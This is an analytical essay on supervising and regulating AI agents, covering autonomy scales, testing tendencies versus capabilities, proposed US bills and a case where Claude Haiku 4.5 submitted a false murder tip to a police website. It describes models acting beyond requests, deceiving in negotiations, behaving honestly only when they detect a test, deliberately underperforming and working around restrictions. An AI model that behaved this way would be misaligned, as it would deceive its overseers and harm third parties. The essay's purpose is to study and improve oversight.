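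Much of this control has to happen in advance. Airliners, for example, have systems that can steer away from a collision faster than a pilot could decide to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think pilots should check beforehand, or have someone else check, whether the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. Designers should make such checks possible. They can also change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving driverless cars separate lanes. The firm could tell its sellers that it never discusses budgets, so that they rarely ask the agent about one.

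The theory has two limits as a guide to supervision. First, a person can have meaningful control over a system and still do wrong with it, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack or a manager picks the purchasing agent because it lies. Second, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge, the theory leaves open whose reasons are relevant and how responsive to them the system must be. If the firm wants the lowest price and the law forbids deception, somebody has to decide which the agent should track before anyone can test whether it does.

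Approval also works better if the approver knows what the agent plans to do. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes the work of Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who want developers to build agents that explain their plans before acting. This would help the employee who approves messages, though a written plan, like written reasoning, can leave out important information.

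### List's rule for high-stakes settings

In his 2021 paper, List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. To get a licence, a developer would have to show that the system meets the same three conditions as a responsible company: moral judgement, information and control. Otherwise, a person or company would have to take full responsibility for what the system does. List wants to stop people from delegating risky decisions to software and then saying that "the algorithm did it". He would leave society to define "high-stakes", but his examples include medicine, finance and war.

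List says engineers could build a moral agent in two ways. They can program moral rules into the system, which makes it easier to verify in advance, but nobody has written morality down completely. They can also train it on examples of good decisions, which may come closer to human judgement but is harder to verify. Anthropic's training on ethical advice is closer to the second approach. List also supports an "ethical black box", a recorder like those on aircraft, so that investigators can reconstruct a system's decisions after an accident.

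For systems that cannot become moral agents, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even when not at fault. A regulator can easily check that this arrangement is in place by reading a contract and an insurance policy. But liability prevents harm only indirectly, by giving owners a reason to be careful, and if a medical system kills a patient, compensation cannot undo the death. List also questions whether society should let systems without moral agency make high-stakes decisions at all.

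The moral-agency route has a different weakness, because an agent can be fit for blame and still be unsafe, as a swindler is. A regulator would also have to find out how often the system acts on its moral judgements, which requires tests like those with the purchasing agent. List's rule is therefore more useful for ensuring that somebody answers for a system than for deciding how closely to watch it.

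Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors propose a less demanding standard, according to The Regulatory Review. They want agents for high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would help the people they work for. Compliance with this standard is easier to test than moral agency because much of the law is written down. But the standard might not stop the purchasing agent, since the law allows a lot of bluffing between businesses.

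### Scales of autonomy

List's rule and the table both apply to systems that act with some independence, so a scale of independence would help. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, based on how broad an agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. Agents at levels 1 and 2 perform narrow tasks under close supervision, while an agent at level 5 chooses and carries out its own tasks with very little human involvement.

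The law on driverless cars is the model for setting oversight this way. Engineers grade the cars by how much of the driving they do, and British law separates journeys with a "user-in-charge" from journeys without one. In both cases, the company behind the self-driving system is responsible for how the car drives itself. Another scale for AI agents, from the AI company Hugging Face, also grades them by their functions and by who decides when and how they act. Soder and colleagues say it leaves out what the agent can access and what role the user plays. This omission is serious because an agent that makes every decision inside a closed test can do less damage than a supervised one with access to a bank account. Yao's three categories classify a particular step, so they suit a court reviewing an accident better than a firm planning ahead.

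The five levels are less precise in the middle. In their summary, Soder and colleagues start to move responsibility from users to developers at level 3, but later they treat users as in charge through level 3 and move it at level 4. The purchasing agent, which has a narrow task but chooses its own tactics, would probably fall near that line. Soder and colleagues also admit that measuring an agent's autonomy is an open research problem.

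The scale gives developers a reason to add controls. If the law held level 5 agents to a higher standard, a developer might prefer to sell a level 4 agent that asks for approval before making a payment. But users might deploy a highly autonomous agent carelessly if having less control always reduced their liability. Soder and colleagues would therefore leave some responsibility with both developers and users.

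A system's level describes what people allow it to do, not what it tends to do, so one firm could run a model at level 2 while another runs the same model at level 5. The tests can help firms choose a level. For example, an agent that lies in 70 of 100 negotiations should not run at level 5.

### Capabilities or tendencies

A rival view is that supervision should depend on what a system can do, what it has access to and how much harm could follow, whatever its tendencies. A bank does this when it caps a new clerk's transfers without first assessing the clerk's honesty. Tendencies are hard to measure in language models because small changes to the test scenario, such as renaming the AI, can alter the result.

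Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Suppose the purchasing agent recognises this in 80% of test runs and is then always honest, but lies 70% of the time when it doesn't. The investigator will see false ceilings in only 0.2 × 70% = 14% of the runs. If the agent never mistakes real sellers for a test, it will give false ceilings in 70% of its dealings with them.

This problem affects good results more than bad ones, because a model trying to pass a test has a reason to hide bad behaviour and usually none to fake it. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it thinks the test is only a game, as Claude Mythos 5 may partly have done when it attacked real systems. That failure still matters, because the model could make the same mistake outside a test.

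Capabilities can also be hard to measure, because a model can deliberately underperform. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter security as a precaution, before establishing whether the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model and Claude Sonnet 4 also included the company's first detailed assessment of misaligned tendencies alongside the safety tests that its policy required, so developers can evidently use both kinds of assessment.

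A rule based only on capabilities would treat an honest purchasing agent and a lying one alike, and would not reward developers for making the lying one more honest. Tests of tendencies can also show what to fix. In its work on misaligned agents, Anthropic argues that concrete failures, such as an agent altering records or hiding a change to code, let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

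Access is the easiest of these to check, because an engineer can list the tools a system has. It therefore makes sense for access and possible harm to set the minimum level of supervision, and for bad test results to raise it. Good test results alone shouldn't lower it. A firm could gradually relax that minimum after monitoring how the agent behaves with real sellers over a long period.

### A shelved model and four bills

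OpenAI recently held back a model because of its tendencies. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company was scrapping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

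In the table's terms, deception suggests harmful intended means, and not checking back suggests a weak response to reasons to stop. A delay is a sensible response to deception, while an approval step might have been enough for the failure to check back. The setback appears to have been moderate, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But a company that sets its own standard can also lower it, and outsiders can judge such a decision only if they know what the standard was.

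Holding back a release also doesn't protect anyone from what a model does inside the company. Ray quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe whether a model is in the company or with users. This matters because Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents all happened during testing.

Members of the US Congress want to give the government a say. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

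- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

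The MONITOR Act would make delayed release the default instead of a company's choice. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to List's proposal, because it combines supervision with a clear rule on who pays. It would also let regulators act on capabilities alone. Its main practical weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and by then a regulator could be supervising very different models.

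These bills are about frontier models, but a purchasing agent's permissions are mostly up to the firm that uses it. A fourth bill, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, deals with permissions directly. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require consumer-facing agents to keep records of their actions and to have their users' authorisation, which must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The same rules would suit a firm's purchasing agent, although the bill would not cover it.

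### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On the police site, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

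The published facts are suggestive about some of the four findings but do not complete a test of any of them:

| Finding | What the public facts show | What an investigator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong goal pursuit | The model finished a task it had set itself, once | Count how often it submits forms on many pages, including pages where reading would be enough |
| Weak response to reasons to stop | It submitted the form although the page concerned a real murder | Use a copy of the site, and add a notice that detectives read every tip |
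| Harmful intended means | It made a false claim, but the task did not require the police to believe it | Tell it that the task is complete once the form is filled in, and see whether it still submits |
| Poor grasp of the real situation | The site was real, but the model may not have treated it that way | Show fresh copies of the model the same page and ask what submitting the form would do |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts cases into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune adds that Anthropic regards most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. That would point to the first two rows. But persistence doesn't fit the false tip well unless a restriction stood in the model's way, and Fortune doesn't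 mention one.

Access is much easier to judge. The model could submit forms on live websites that nobody had chosen in advance, apparently without human approval. That was enough to justify a restriction before anyone had measured the model's tendencies, so the case supports the rival view.

Anthropic also responded by restricting access. According to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. This makes the evaluations less realistic, but using copies of websites could preserve much of the evaluations' value.

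According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks some of the failures might have been prevented by clearer tasks that specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic also notes that people give models vague tasks every day, so it relies on training and automated filters as well. In this case the vague task came from people, who gave a model random pages from the real internet and told it to do something with them. Under the tracing condition, it matters whether any of them had considered that a page might belong to the police. If each submission had required approval, one of them would have seen the form in time to stop it.
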